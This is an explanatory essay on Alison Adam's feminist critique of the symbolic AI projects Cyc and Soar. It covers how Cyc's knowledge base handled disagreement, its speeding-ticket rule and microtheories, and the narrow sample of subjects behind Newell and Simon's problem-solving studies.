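# Alison Adam's critique of Cyc and Soar in "Artificial Knowing"

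## What did Alison Adam ask about artificial intelligence?

In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), Alison Adam asked what artificial intelligence researchers took knowledge to be and who they thought had it. Adam was a lecturer in computation at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology and had worked as a systems analyst. Her two main cases were Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down the common sense that people share in a form a computer can use, and Soar, a general problem-solving program that Allen Newell built with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom.

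Cyc and Soar make a useful pair because their approaches differed. Lenat expected intelligence to come from a very large stock of knowledge, and thought the machinery that reasons over it mattered little. Newell's group worked on the machinery. Cyc was also a serious example to criticize. The philosopher Jack Copeland (1997), in *CYC*, called it the most severe test to date of the idea that a machine can think by handling explicit statements. If the same assumption about knowledge appears in both projects, the quirks of one team cannot easily explain it. Two cases are still limited evidence about the field, and Adam offers them as examples of her concerns, not as a survey.

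### Expert systems and their brittleness

Cyc and Soar belong to symbolic AI, which stores knowledge as explicit symbols and reasons over them with logic or rules. Most AI now uses machine learning instead. *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022), a reappraisal of Adam's book, points out that machine learning extracts statistical patterns from data, without engineers typing in the facts.

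The expert system, a kind of symbolic program, is central to Adam's argument. Pinto quotes her book's explanation of it in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a student's guide to Adam from York University in Toronto. An expert system draws on the knowledge of one or more specialists in a field such as law or medicine, and should give advice about as good as theirs, about as fast. Its two main parts are a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to a particular case to answer a question or work out further facts.

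Such programs did well inside their field but failed badly just outside it, a weakness that AI researchers called brittleness. Adam and Furnival (1995), in *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, a paper on AI and sex discrimination law, mention medical systems that ask male patients whether they are pregnant. This could happen because pregnancy bears on many diagnoses and drug choices, so the knowledge base has rules about it. Doctors don't need a rule that men do not get pregnant, so they don't think to tell the programmer. The programmer can add the missing rule afterwards, but there will be other gaps. Adam and Furnival also describe a tax program that can give no advice on social security law, whereas a human tax expert knows at least the rudiments. Lenat's remedy was to supply the common sense once, in bulk, for every expert system to share.

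Adam saw a further problem in these programs that adding more facts would not fix. Margaret Welbank's 1983 review of how to get knowledge out of experts gave what Adam and Furnival call the classic good advice, to find a single expert because several will not agree. They read this as a tacit admission that a traditional expert system is better off without a plurality of views. Their point holds even if the reason for the advice was practical, since contradictory rules make a program hard to run and interviewing one expert costs less than interviewing five. The finished program still presents one person's judgement as what anyone with enough expertise would know, and it no longer matters whose judgement it was.

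### "S knows that p"

English-speaking philosophers often discuss knowledge using the formula "S knows that p", where S is any knower and p is a proposition, such as that Paris is in France. They try to find conditions, the same for every S, under which the formula holds: p is true, S believes p, S has good grounds for believing it, and perhaps something more.

Adam builds the centre of her book around the two letters, S and p. The first two chapters set out her feminist sources and the history of AI. Chapter three, *The Knowing Subject in AI*, examines S, the "knowing subject", which is her term for the person or group whose knowledge is at issue. Chapter four examines p. The last two chapters look for alternatives, first in artificial life and then in AI projects that feminists might build.

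Adam argues that symbolic AI took this picture of knowledge from rationalist philosophy, and that the picture permeates the design of the systems. For her, the consequences lie "not so much in the way they are used", since Cyc and Soar were both still some way from public use, as in what the systems indirectly convey about "the nature of knowers and knowledge". She is criticizing a theory of knowledge hidden in a design, not claiming that Cyc had harmed anybody. She could hardly have claimed that in 1998, since Keyes and Creel report that Cyc was first thought ready for commercial use in 2016.

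To support a thesis of this kind, Adam needs the builders' books, the way Cyc files disagreements, and the experiments behind Soar, but not evidence about users. Even if her argument succeeds completely, it leaves open whether the programs do harm, because a program can rest on a narrow theory of knowledge and do no damage. Adam and Furnival had gone a little further in 1995, though only to raise a possibility. They wrote that Cyc could be designed to reinforce existing prejudice or to expose it.

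Adam also differs from AI's better-known critics. Hubert Dreyfus, John Searle and Roger Penrose all asked, in different ways, whether AI could succeed in producing intelligence. Adam and Furnival object that such critiques do not address race, class or gender, and so do not address how a system represents what different social groups know. They see success more as a cultural matter of whether people can accept and use such systems in their working lives.

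Adam relies for the S half of the argument on the philosopher Lorraine Code, who asked as early as 1981 whether the sex of the knower makes a difference to knowledge. In *Taking Subjectivity into Account* (1993), Code begins from the requirement that the conditions for knowledge hold for any knower. If they do, it cannot matter who S is. People must then be able to set aside their own circumstances and take the "view from nowhere", a standpoint that supposedly belongs to no one and is therefore valid for everyone.

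Lorraine Code denies that anyone occupies a neutral standpoint. She notes that philosophers' examples of knowledge are about apples, envelopes, coins, sticks and coloured patches. They rarely mention knowing another person. She argues that these examples come from the experience of a privileged group, which then treats them as the pattern for all knowledge.

Code's main example is Richard Foley's book *The Theory of Epistemic Rationality*. Foley counts a belief as warranted for S if S personally finds it proof against argument. But he assumes throughout that S is normal, "one of us", with no bizarre or outlandish beliefs, and he moves freely from "S" to "we". Code argues that this "we" means the propertied, educated, white men who form the dominant group in western capitalist societies. Adam applied the point to computing. In a passage that Keyes and Creel quote, she describes the builders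 of Cyc as credited with an authoritative "non-weird" perspective on the world.

The formula itself leaves open who S is, so a philosopher can say that what S can know depends on where S lives and what has happened to S. Code more or less grants this, since she denies that the formula captures the essence of the theories that use it. She has found a habit of filling the S position with people like oneself without noticing. Foley's book illustrates the habit, but one book cannot show how common it is. Still, the habit probably matters more in AI than in philosophy, because a philosopher can leave S unspecified, while a knowledge engineer has to enter something specific. This makes Adam's use of Code more than a simple borrowing.

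The p half of Adam's question starts from a different distinction, between propositional knowledge and skill knowledge. Propositional knowledge is knowing that something is so, which a sentence can state. Skill knowledge is knowing how to do something, and the person who has it may not be able to put all of it into words. For example, someone can read an entire cycling manual and still be unable to ride a bicycle. Since a knowledge base holds only sentences or rules, Adam suspects that it leaves out much of what people know, particularly what they know through having bodies.

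Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something is fundamentally different from knowing that something is true. The article *Gilbert Ryle and the Chinese Skeptic* uses the name "propositionalists" for those who think that knowing how to ride a bicycle is simply having internalized the rules for riding it, in propositional form. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, likewise argues that knowing how to do something is knowledge of facts. His argument gives Cyc only limited support, because he defends it by rejecting the idea that knowing a fact is purely contemplative. On his view, such knowledge can be bound up directly with action, whereas a sentence in a database is not, unless some further machinery connects it to action. Adam could therefore give up the strict distinction and keep most of her complaint.

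Adam and Furnival link this to gender through work. They cite the sociologist Hilary Rose, who argued that looking after children and adults is a source of knowledge, and that a theory of knowledge based on mind and reason makes it invisible. Pinto, in *Expert Systems*, reads Adam as saying that skill makes up a large part of women's knowledge. Other feminists had reservations about claims this strong. Code's entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Feminist epistemology* (1998), says that most feminists of the period resisted any simple pairing of men with detached, scientific methods and women with connected, interpretive ones. It is safer to say that people have tended to rank know-how below "knowledge properly so called", and have given work that fell mostly to women a lower status as a result.

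### Which feminist epistemology?

Feminist epistemology is the study of how gender and social position affect who counts as a knower and what counts as knowledge. Adam and Furnival distinguish three strands of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Social Epistemology* traces this division to Sandra Harding's 1986 book *The Science Question in Feminism*.

In this scheme, feminist empiricists hold that sexist science is bad science, and that scientists can remove the bias by following their own neutral procedures more strictly. Adam and Furnival think this is not radical enough, because it tacitly keeps the man as the norm. They compare it to the "equal rights" approach in law. Under Britain's Sex Discrimination Act of 1975, a woman had to prove that she had been treated worse than a man would have been in the same circumstances, so men's lives remained the standard. In AI,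 the corresponding worry would be that an engineer could delete every sexist sentence from a knowledge base but keep the assumption that a single knower can represent everybody.

This is a little unfair to the empiricists of 1995. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the leading feminist empiricists of the 1990s, including Helen Longino and Lynn Nelson, did not blame sexism on bad science alone and did not trust the traditional norms to correct it. Adam and Furnival even take their notion of "cognitive authority", the higher standing of some claims over others, partly from a book by Nelson subtitled *From Quine to a Feminist Empiricism*.

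Standpoint theory descends from Marxism. Its supporters argue that oppressed people can see through the prevailing ideology and understand society more truly than those above them, and that a better "successor science" could be built on that understanding. Rose wanted to base one on women's caring work. Adam and Furnival would like to see an actual example of a successor science, and they question why being oppressed should make a person's description of the world accurate. They add that standpoint theory, like empiricism, relies on the idea of a single truth, which leaves too little room for the variety of human experience.

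That variety draws them to feminist postmodernism, whose adherents reject universal claims to truth and insist that every observer has a particular perspective. Their doubt about it is political, because if no account is truer than another, then anything goes, and "for feminist politics anything does not go". They leave the field with the challenge of embracing relativism about knowledge without abandoning political and ethical commitments.

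Relativism is a real difficulty for Adam's own project. Her claim that Cyc's universal common sense is in fact the common sense of a particular group is a claim about how things are, and a thoroughgoing relativist will have trouble making it. Code avoids this difficulty by insisting on a realist core. She argues that earthquakes, trees and diseases do not change to suit anyone's wishes, and that people who want to change their circumstances need explanations that fit those circumstances. Nearly everything Adam says about the S in AI requires nothing more relativist than Code's position.

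### The papers, 1993 to 2000

Adam developed the argument in a series of articles. The first, on "gendered knowledge", appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 1993. The title of the next, "Who Knows How? Who Knows That?" (1994), already outlines the book's plan. By 1995, in *Artificial intelligence and women's knowledge*, she contrasted the usual debate over whether true AI is possible with her own two questions: whose knowledge a system represents and what type of knowledge it is.

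She published a longer paper the same year, *A Feminist Critique of Artificial Intelligence* (1995), in the *European Journal of Women's Studies*. Vendramin (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Gender-Free?*, quotes its central charge, that symbolic AI systems involve "a deletion of the subject". Adam adds that she does not think the deletion was deliberate, because the builders were following classical epistemology, in which the knower's identity had never been considered essential. She is therefore not accusing Lenat or Newell of bad faith.

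In their 1995 paper, Adam and Furnival tried to apply the theory. The paper describes a prototype for advising people who suspected that they had suffered sex discrimination at work, which Furnival wrote in the programming language Prolog for a master's dissertation. The user enters the features of her case, and the program finds similar past cases and suggests next steps, but she decides whether to go ahead. Adam and Furnival lacked the time and money to test it on a wider public, so the prototype shows that someone can design a system with the knower in mind, but not yet that users are better off for it.

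Adam made the charge more sharply in *Deleting the Subject* (2000), published after the book in *Minds and Machines*, a journal for philosophers of AI. In a passage quoted by Vendramin, she argues that treating the knower's identity as unimportant "disguises an implicit hierarchy of knowers" that favours the people who design and build the systems. Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) still use the argument in *Abstracted Away*, citing both the 1993 and the 2000 papers in an account of their own alienation as young AI researchers.

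## Whose knowledge does Cyc contain?

Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started Cyc in 1984 because they thought a computer could not learn much from English text until it already knew a lot about the world. Lenat (1995), in *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure*, gives the example of police who arrested demonstrators "because they feared violence". Readers take "they" to mean the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", readers take it to mean the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. Lenat concluded that people would have to type in about a million pieces of background knowledge before a program could pick up the rest by reading.

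By 1995 the work on Cyc had taken about a hundred person-years. The builders entered each piece of knowledge as an assertion, a fact or rule in a formal language based on logic. Typical assertions were that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. The inference engine drew new conclusions from these assertions.

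Asked whether surgeons are likely to be masons, Cyc would conclude that they rarely are. It had entries that surgeons are doctors and that masons are builders, and a general rule that any two professions are probably unconnected unless one is a specialization of the other. Its inference engine would find nothing that made either profession a kind of the other, so it would apply the rule. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, so this rule saved its developers from typing roughly a million entries such as "Doctors are rarely plumbers". The rule was a default that a more specific entry could override. It fits professional careers in a rich country well, but is less accurate in a village where the same man farms, lays bricks and drives the bus.

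Lenat wanted Cyc to contain what he called consensus knowledge, the things people know and assume everyone else knows. In a 1990 book that Adam and Furnival quote, Lenat and Ramanathan Guha described it as what a person needs to know to understand a one-volume encyclopedia. That includes things no encyclopedia would print, such as that a person in Manchester has their left foot there too. They hoped that by 1999 "no one would even think about having a computer" without Cyc running on it, just as nobody in 1990 would buy one without an operating system. In *CYC: A Midterm Report* (1990), they also argued that the project might be finished in another five years.

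### Knowledge and mere belief

Adam's argument starts from the word "consensus". Lenat and Guha assume a single consensus reality that everyone shares. They wrote, half joking, that Cyc's knowledge belonged equally to professors, waitresses, six-year-olds and "even a lawyer". Adam and Furnival found hardly any other mention of a knower, which the assumption explains, since nobody needs to record who knows something if everyone knows it. So they looked at how Cyc handles disagreement, where its builders could not avoid the question of who knows what.

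Disagreement is a technical problem for a program that reasons by logic because, as Yuret points out in *Microtheories* (1997), a single contradiction lets it prove anything. Suppose the knowledge base contains both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The first statement implies that either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese. The second rules out Paris being in France, so the moon must be made of cheese. To avoid such contradictions, Cyc's builders entered one side of a dispute as knowledge and gave the other a belief tag, which recorded that certain people believe it.

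Entries without a belief tag belonged to what the builders called "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe". With this name, the builders openly acknowledged that the knowledge was theirs. But the same label covered everything from the number of arms people have to how the police behave, and didn't show which entries another group might dispute.

Lenat and Guha were warier of agreement among other people. They accepted that physical observation or other believers could support a belief, but warned that "cobelieving communities make it easy to propagate rumors, prejudice, and superstition". Adam and Furnival ask whether women, children and ethnic minorities might be among these suspect communities, though they cite no entry that treats anyone this way. Cyc's builders were also a cobelieving community, and their agreement was enough to make an entry count as knowledge.

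Economics was the subject in which Cyc's builders accepted rival models, such as a Marxist one and a capitalist one. To judge from Adam and Furnival's reply, Lenat and Guha argued that the real world shows it is fruitless to hold on to a single economic model. Adam and Furnival answer that this reflects economics' reputation as inexact, whereas people think of physics as exact. On their reading, the builders allowed rival models only in subjects they already considered unsettled. Even in those subjects, Cyc had to treat one model as its own and the others as mere beliefs.

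Adam concludes, in a passage that Keyes and Creel quote, that "middle-class, male, professional knowledge" passes for everyone's. This step has the least evidence behind it, because Adam and Furnival infer what the entries contain from who wrote them, without sampling the entries. Some of the builders were also women. Shepherd was there from the start, and Lenat names Karen Pittman and Kathy Burns among the key people who joined later. A woman with the same education might well have written the same rule about professions, so the argument is more convincing about class and occupation than about sex.

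Lenat's 1995 article contains a better example than most of Adam and Furnival's. It describes a prototype that used Cyc to check personnel records for violations of common sense. The program might flag a record showing that an employee was hired before being born, or that an employee had more than one spouse at the same time. The article presents both as the same sort of mistake. The first is an error anywhere, but the second, though an error or a crime in much of the world, is a lawful marriage in many countries.

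To read an American newspaper, a program needs to know what American journalists expect their readers to assume, whether or not the assumptions are true, so Lenat has a good reason to collect them. The assumptions do harm when the program also uses them to decide whose records look wrong, as in the personnel example.

### The speeding ticket

Adam's best-known example is an entry that Lenat and Guha tagged as knowledge rather than belief. It states that "you are not likely to get a speeding ticket" for going less than 5 m.p.h. over the limit, and it applies to America in the middle and late twentieth century. As Keyes and Creel report the argument, a driver's sex, age, race and type of car may all affect the chance of a ticket, and if so, that chance does not depend on speed alone.

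The speed limit and the radar reading do not depend on who is driving, but the driver may affect whether an officer stops the car and then whether the officer writes a ticket or gives a warning. The word "you" therefore stands for a driver whom the police usually let off. The builders noticed that the rule would not hold everywhere or always, because they limited it to one country and a few decades, but they did not limit it to some drivers. This is good evidence for Adam, since it shows which differences occurred to the people who wrote the rule.

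However, "not likely" is vague enough to be true of groups that the police treat quite differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that the police ticket one in five drivers who are well over the speed limit. Among drivers less than 5 m.p.h. over, they ticket one in a hundred from group A and one in ten from group B. A ticket for going just over the limit is unlikely in both groups, so the entry is true of both.

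Suppose a driver with a ticket insists on having been only just over the limit. In group A, about one ticket in 21 goes to such a driver, compared with one in three in group B. A program that used Cyc's rule to judge the claim would disbelieve drivers from both groups equally, and would be wrong about seven times as often for group B. Keyes and Creel call the entry common knowledge but not uncontroversial. The example supports a stronger criticism, because even if everyone accepts the entry, the conclusions a program draws from it can be much less reliable for some people than for others.

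### Do microtheories answer Adam?

Adam and Furnival cite only one work by Cyc's builders, the 1990 book, and by then the builders had begun to change the design. Lenat recalls in *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998) that it had become harder and harder to fit every fact and rule into one flat world. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, the team divided the knowledge base into contexts, or microtheories. Guha did most of the implementation, which led to his 1991 doctoral thesis. Yuret notes that the 1990 book does not mention microtheories and that most assertions were at first in one default microtheory. Cyc had more than 500 microtheories by 1996 and, by Lenat's account, thousands by 1998.

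A microtheory is a bundle of assertions that are consistent within one context but may conflict with other bundles, together with a list of assumptions. To use an assertion outside its microtheory, Cyc has to add any assumption that the new context does not share. Lenat's example is a microtheory about infantry combat that explicitly assumes people are male by default. In that context, the rule "almost everyone over 30 has a wife" may be true. When Cyc moves the rule to a military context without the assumption, it becomes "almost every man over 30 has a wife". Adam and Furnival had complained that British discrimination law implicitly treated the man as the norm. In Lenat's example, an engineer has made that norm explicit, so others can see it and Cyc can correct for it.

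Lenat also planned to describe each context along twelve dimensions, including time and culture. He divided culture further by categories such as sex, age, generation, religion, ancestry, region and kind of work. This would meet two of Adam and Furnival's objections, that common sense differs between cultures and that it changes over time. They mention a 1994 case in which a father won custody of his two children because his ex-wife "worked too hard", despite the common assumption that children are better off with their mother. Cyc's builders could use contexts to record the older assumption as one that people held in a certain place until a certain date.

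Microtheories can treat opposing beliefs more evenly than belief tags, which marked only the minority's beliefs. Lenat imagines one microtheory for the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members believed that a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp, and another for the editorial position of the *New York Times*. If Cyc moves the cult's claim into the newspaper's context, it must add the condition "if the Heaven's Gate cult's beliefs are right". By the same logic, it would have to add a condition to the newspaper's opinions if it moved them into the cult's context.

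Even so, Lenat's culture dimension describes the people an assertion is about, not the people who know it. A separate dimension, which he called sophistication, covers who already knows the material or could understand it. There he calls gender and religion "at best only weakly relevant to comprehension". They may well matter little to whether someone can follow a sentence, but the dimension also covers who already knows a fact, and a driver whom the police often stop is likely to know things about traffic police that other drivers do not. So Cyc could have a context about women drivers while its builders still thought a knower's sex hardly mattered, which is the assumption Adam was attacking.

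The builders also had to notice an assumption before they could write it down. Lenat takes the rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella" and lists more than twenty conditions behind it, among them that the person has a free hand and lives in a culture that uses umbrellas against rain. He adds that "at any given moment, one has the illusion of having found them all". Builders found a missing condition when someone recognized that Cyc had given a wrong answer. A builder whom the police rarely stopped would never have seen anything wrong with the speeding rule's answers. In practice, the team spelled out few of these assumptions. Lenat admits that doing so brought little short-term benefit because moving assertions between contexts took so much computing.

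Microtheories therefore resolve the complaint that Cyc could hold only one view of the world, but Cyc's builders still decide which views get a context and what each one assumes. Yuret suggests going further, with a program that stores every entry with the date and the name of the person who typed it, and gives all the different answers with their sources. Cyc's language could already express part of this, since one of Lenat's sample assertions is that an expert entered most of the rules about meningitis in 1975. But the user would have to choose between the answers, and Lenat wanted a program that could draw its own conclusions.

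### Two arms, two legs and relativism

Another of Cyc's untagged entries was the plain fact that people have two arms and two legs. Adam and Furnival ask whether this is really unquestionable, and answer that common sense differs between cultures. This is a weak answer, because it is hard to think of a culture that disagrees about how many arms people usually have.

A better reply is that the entry is harmless as biology but can do harm as a standard, because it makes people without two arms the exception. A program that plans a building or a job around people with two working arms uses the entry as a norm, whatever its author intended. Adam and Furnival raise a similar concern when they worry that Cyc could present a view of disabled people's rights as common knowledge. The speeding rule has a different problem, which is that it may give a poor estimate of the facts for some drivers. Correcting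 that rule, unlike the entry about arms, requires better information, in this case about policing.

Adam and Furnival claim more than their examples require. They argue that checking physics against the real world is no more meaningful than checking economics against it, because people see the world only through their theories. They cite the philosopher W. V. Quine, and sociologists of science who had moved away from appeals to the real world. But an observation that depends on a theory can still contradict that theory. Their complaint about Cyc also depends on such observations, since a critic would have to count tickets to show that the speeding rule misleads some drivers.

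Lenat himself defined Cyc's contents by what people agree on, so Adam and Furnival did not need to make such a strong claim. In 1998 he wrote that an entry could be a simplification or even a misconception, so long as everyone agreed on it. One of his examples is that every animal has a mother and a father, which is false of animals that reproduce asexually. By that definition, whether an entry belongs in Cyc depends on who agrees with it, and a survey could test that. Even someone who thinks there is only one true account of the world can ask whether waitresses and six-year-olds agree with Cyc's builders.

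### What became of Cyc

Computers in 1999 did not come with Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Lucid, a new company trying to find customers for Cyc. Lucid had worked with the Cleveland Clinic on a system that let doctors look for patients for clinical studies by typing a request in English. The system was meant to give a chain of reasons for each patient it chose.

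Liu (2025), in the essay *Cyc*, judges the project a failure. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence, despite 40 years, about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and adds that the company's secrecy made matters worse. Guha is more positive, saying in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that techniques rooted in Cyc, including ways to represent context, have touched most people's lives.

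Cyc's failure does not show that Adam was right, nor would its success have refuted her. A knowledge base that represented every social group fairly could have failed too, because typing in facts is slow and reasoning over millions of them is hard. If Cyc had learned to read newspapers, as Lenat hoped, that would have shown that its builders' common sense was enough for reading newspapers, not that everybody shared it. The project's outcome mattered much more to the argument of Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted that anyone could write common sense down as facts and rules.

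### From typed facts to training data

Keyes and Creel argue that Adam's question about whose knowledge a system contains has become more pressing with machine learning. Engineers no longer type in the facts, but they still choose the data, and they often choose what is free and plentiful, such as photographs from Flickr, articles from Wikipedia and web pages archived by CommonCrawl. People who rarely post or write there have little influence on what a system learns. Developers also decide which problems a system should solve, and better data would not change that.

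Keyes and Creel think that adding the missing people is not enough. When critics showed that facial recognition was biased, companies used the criticism to justify surveilling more kinds of people. Some groups also have good reasons to keep their data to themselves. Keyes and Creel propose federated learning, in which participants train a model on their own data and share only the resulting changes, so no company has to collect all the data in one place. They favour a multitask version, which can produce different models for different participants. This would spread control more widely than Cyc's design did, though someone would still have to set up the system and decide who takes part.

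A language model differs from Cyc in ways that both help and hurt Adam's case. Its training text contains the disagreements that Cyc's builders had to resolve or tag, so it can explain both Marxist and capitalist economics without adopting either. But it has no entry on speeding tickets that an engineer could look up and correct, as Cyc does. It also gives some default answer when a user doesn't ask for a particular point of view. Researchers can test whose views that default resembles by giving a model an opinion survey and comparing its answers with those of different groups of respondents.

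## Whose reasoning does Soar model?

Cyc's builders relied on their own sense of what everybody knows. Allen Newell's group had more evidence, because they recorded people solving problems and wrote programs to match the recordings. Adam's objection to Soar is mainly about who those people were and what they were doing.

Keyes and Creel's description of Soar as a response to Cyc does not fit the dates. Cyc began in 1984, but Laird and Rosenbloom, who built Soar with Newell, date Soar from 1982 in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), their review of his career. Many of Soar's ideas go back to the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began in 1957. Soar therefore grew out of psychology independently of Cyc, which makes it a better second case for Adam's critique than a reply to Cyc would have been.

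### A puzzle as a search

Newell and Simon thought that people solve unfamiliar problems by searching. The solver starts in one situation, or state, and tries to reach another, the goal, by applying operators, which are steps that turn one state into the next. The states and operators form a problem space. This space is usually far too big to explore in full, so the solver uses rules of thumb, called heuristics, to choose which operators to try.

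One of their puzzles was an addition in which each letter stands for a different digit:

```
  D O N A L D
+ G E R A L D
-------------
  R O B E R T
```

The solver knows at the start that D is 5. That leaves nine letters and nine digits, which can be matched in 362,880 ways. A state here is a partial list of digits and carries, and an operator is a step such as working through a column or trying a digit.

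In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0, with a carry of 1. The next column is L + L + 1, which must be odd, so R is odd. The most useful column is the second from the left, where O + E gives O. This can happen only if E and any carry add to 0 or 10. T is already 0, so E must be 9, with a carry of 1 coming in and another going out. The left-hand column is then 5 + G + 1 = R. Since R is odd, greater than 6 and not 9, it is 7, and G is 1.

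One of Newell and Simon's subjects took a less direct route. Laird and Rosenbloom describe part of the record in which the subject has found that T is 0, considers making R 7, and works out that L would be 3 and G would be 1 or 2, depending on the carry. But L cannot be 3, because 3 + 3 + 1 makes 7 with nothing to carry, so A + A would be even and E could not be 9. L must be 8, and the full sum is 526485 + 197485 = 723970. Newell and Simon wanted a theory that explained the indirect steps as well as the answer.

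Laird and Rosenbloom add that the puzzle gets easier if the solver tracks carries and which letters are odd or even. Two people can therefore search different problem spaces for the same puzzle.

### Impasses and chunks

Soar stores its long-term knowledge as production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the contents of working memory, where Soar holds the current state. For example, a rule might propose adding up any column whose digits are known. On each cycle, Soar gathers all the next steps its rules propose and picks the best.

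Sometimes the rules don't determine which step to take next, which Soar's builders call an impasse. Suppose that, after finding T, Soar has rules proposing both the L + L column and the O + E column, but no rule that ranks one above the other. It then creates a subgoal of choosing between them and searches for a way to do that. It might try both columns and find that O + E fixes E at once, while L + L shows only that R is odd. Soar then goes back to the puzzle and works on the O + E column.

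Soar also stores the result as a new rule, perhaps to start with a column that has the same letter above and below the line. The next time the same situation comes up, the new rule fires and there is no impasse. This way of learning from impasses is called chunking.

Newell called this fixed machinery an architecture, and compared it to a computer's hardware and a person's knowledge to the software. He had complained in 1973 that psychologists were running one experiment after another without putting the results together. He thought they already had enough data to determine much of the structure of the mind, if a single theory had to account for all of it. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he offered Soar as a candidate for this theory because it used the same few mechanisms for learning and for every task, routine or difficult.

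### The people in the recordings

The evidence behind this approach came from people who thought aloud as they worked on problems. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, describes how Newell and Simon analysed these remarks. They first worked out the subject's problem space from the concepts and moves the subject mentioned. Then they translated each remark into a step through that space. Next they looked at all the points where the subject made a certain move and asked what those points had in common, which gave them a rule for when the subject would make it. Finally, they turned the rules into a program and compared its behaviour with the subject's.

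Production rules, which have an if-then form, entered the theory through this work. The General Problem Solver chose whatever step would most reduce the distance to the goal. Subjects working on letter puzzles often responded to particular features of the situation instead, and production rules described this better. Newell recalled that the idea was "derived entirely from the data analysis". The recordings shaped the form of the theory as well as its details, so it matters more who was recorded.

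Adam found that Newell and Simon's *Human Problem Solving* (1972) doesn't specify who its subjects were, but her close reading suggests that they were all men and mostly students at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Their tasks were formal logic, chess and letter puzzles. Lucy Suchman (2019) gives a fuller account of Adam's reading than most in *Feministische Science & Technology Studies (STS) und die Wissenschaften vom Künstlichen*, the German translation of a 2008 essay. Keyes and Creel say that all the subjects were undergraduates at the university, but they also say in a footnote that one had not been to college, so "mostly" is safer.

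Adam concludes that a theory of human problem solving rests on a few "technically educated, young, male, probably middle-class, probably white, college students". As "probably" indicates, she is inferring their class and race. She also places the work in the late 1960s and early 1970s, which seems to be about ten years too late, though this doesn't weaken her argument. Laird and Rosenbloom say that most of the book drew on work from the late 1950s and early 1960s.

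Adam's main complaint is that Newell and Simon treated these facts as irrelevant. According to Suchman, Adam thinks that anyone who claims a theory is general must show that such details don't matter. Cognitive scientists instead accepted the book as having shown that all intelligent behaviour is a form of problem solving.

### How much does the sample matter?

Newell and Simon had a reason for paying little attention to who their subjects were. In an article based on the last chapter of *Human Problem Solving*, they claim that "a few, and only a few, gross characteristics" of human thinking stay the same across tasks and people. People do one thing at a time, hold only a handful of symbols in short-term memory, and take five or ten seconds to store something permanently. Otherwise, people adapt to the task, so the task explains most of what they do.

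The narrow sample matters little for the memory limits, because Simon and Newell took the figures from other psychologists' experiments on recall and rote learning, not from the Carnegie students. It would also be surprising if women had no limit on short-term memory.

The narrow sample is a bigger worry for claims about strategy. Someone with a technical education has practised algebra and is likely to notice that L + L + 1 must be odd. Someone without it may guess, ask for help or give up. The sample gives no reason to think that the theory is true of people without a technical education, though it doesn't show that the theory is false of them.

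Ohlsson, who trained in the method at Carnegie Mellon, reaches a similar conclusion without raising gender. He argues that Newell and Simon had no systematic way to combine results from different people, and that their search for general problem-solving strategies failed. The method explained one person at a time and took immense work. Newell tried to automate it but never produced a useful program. Adding women to the sample would have made it fairer, but Newell and Simon would still have had no way to generalize from individual explanations to everyone.

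The strongest part of Adam's objection concerns the "rather unnatural tasks" rather than the sample, though she mentions the tasks almost as an afterthought. Retired nurses given the DONALD puzzle would probably search too, because a puzzle with fixed rules and one right answer leaves little else to do. On Simon and Newell's own account, watching people do puzzles mostly reveals what puzzles are like. It can't show that people are searching a problem space when they comfort a child or run a meeting.

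### Thinking alone

Adam also objected that the subjects worked alone. According to the student guide from York University, she argues that Soar treats problem solving as an individual activity and so leaves no room for people to solve problems together. Soar also assumes that the solver wants to reach the goal it has been given.

Newell had studied group decision-making in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, where researchers recorded the telephone calls of a crew working in a full-scale mock-up of an air defence station. Laird and Rosenbloom call this a precursor of the think-aloud studies. When Newell and his colleagues moved to puzzles, they still recorded people, but studied individuals instead of a crew. Their own research was collaborative, too. Newell and Simon, in Pittsburgh, built an early program with Shaw, in California, by telephone, teletype and travel.

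Adam draws on the philosopher Annette Baier to challenge the ideal of the autonomous knower, who needs nobody else in order to reason well. In *Cartesian persons* (1981), Baier argued that people are "second persons" before they are anything else. A child becomes a person through long dependence on others, who address the child as "you". From them the child learns to say "I" and to think about its own thoughts. On this view, people learn from each other how to reason independently, and a theory that starts with the lone reasoner leaves out how that reasoner developed.

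Newell and Simon could accept all this and still say that, once a student has learned to add, the next twenty minutes of puzzle-solving happen in one head. Baier's point doesn't refute a model of those twenty minutes, but it is much more damaging to a theory of the whole mind, which also has to explain where the student's problem space came from. In the General Problem Solver, a programmer supplied the problem space. According to Ohlsson, Newell and Simon suggested in the early 1970s that researchers should turn to the origin of problem spaces and strategies. Much of the answer must be that people learn them from others.

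### Fitting Soar to other people

By the time Newell proposed Soar as a unified theory, its supporters were no longer relying only on the old recordings. In *Toward a Unified Theory of Immediate Reasoning in Soar* (1989), Polk, Newell and Lewis applied it to four kinds of short reasoning task, using results from other psychologists' experiments. In one task, people read where a fork, a plate, a knife and other objects are, then draw conclusions about the arrangement. Soar builds a single model of the scene, so the theory predicts more mistakes when the description fits more than one arrangement. People got 70 per cent of the problems right when only one arrangement was possible, 46 per cent when there were several but a conclusion still followed, and 8 per cent when no conclusion followed, which is the order the theory predicted.

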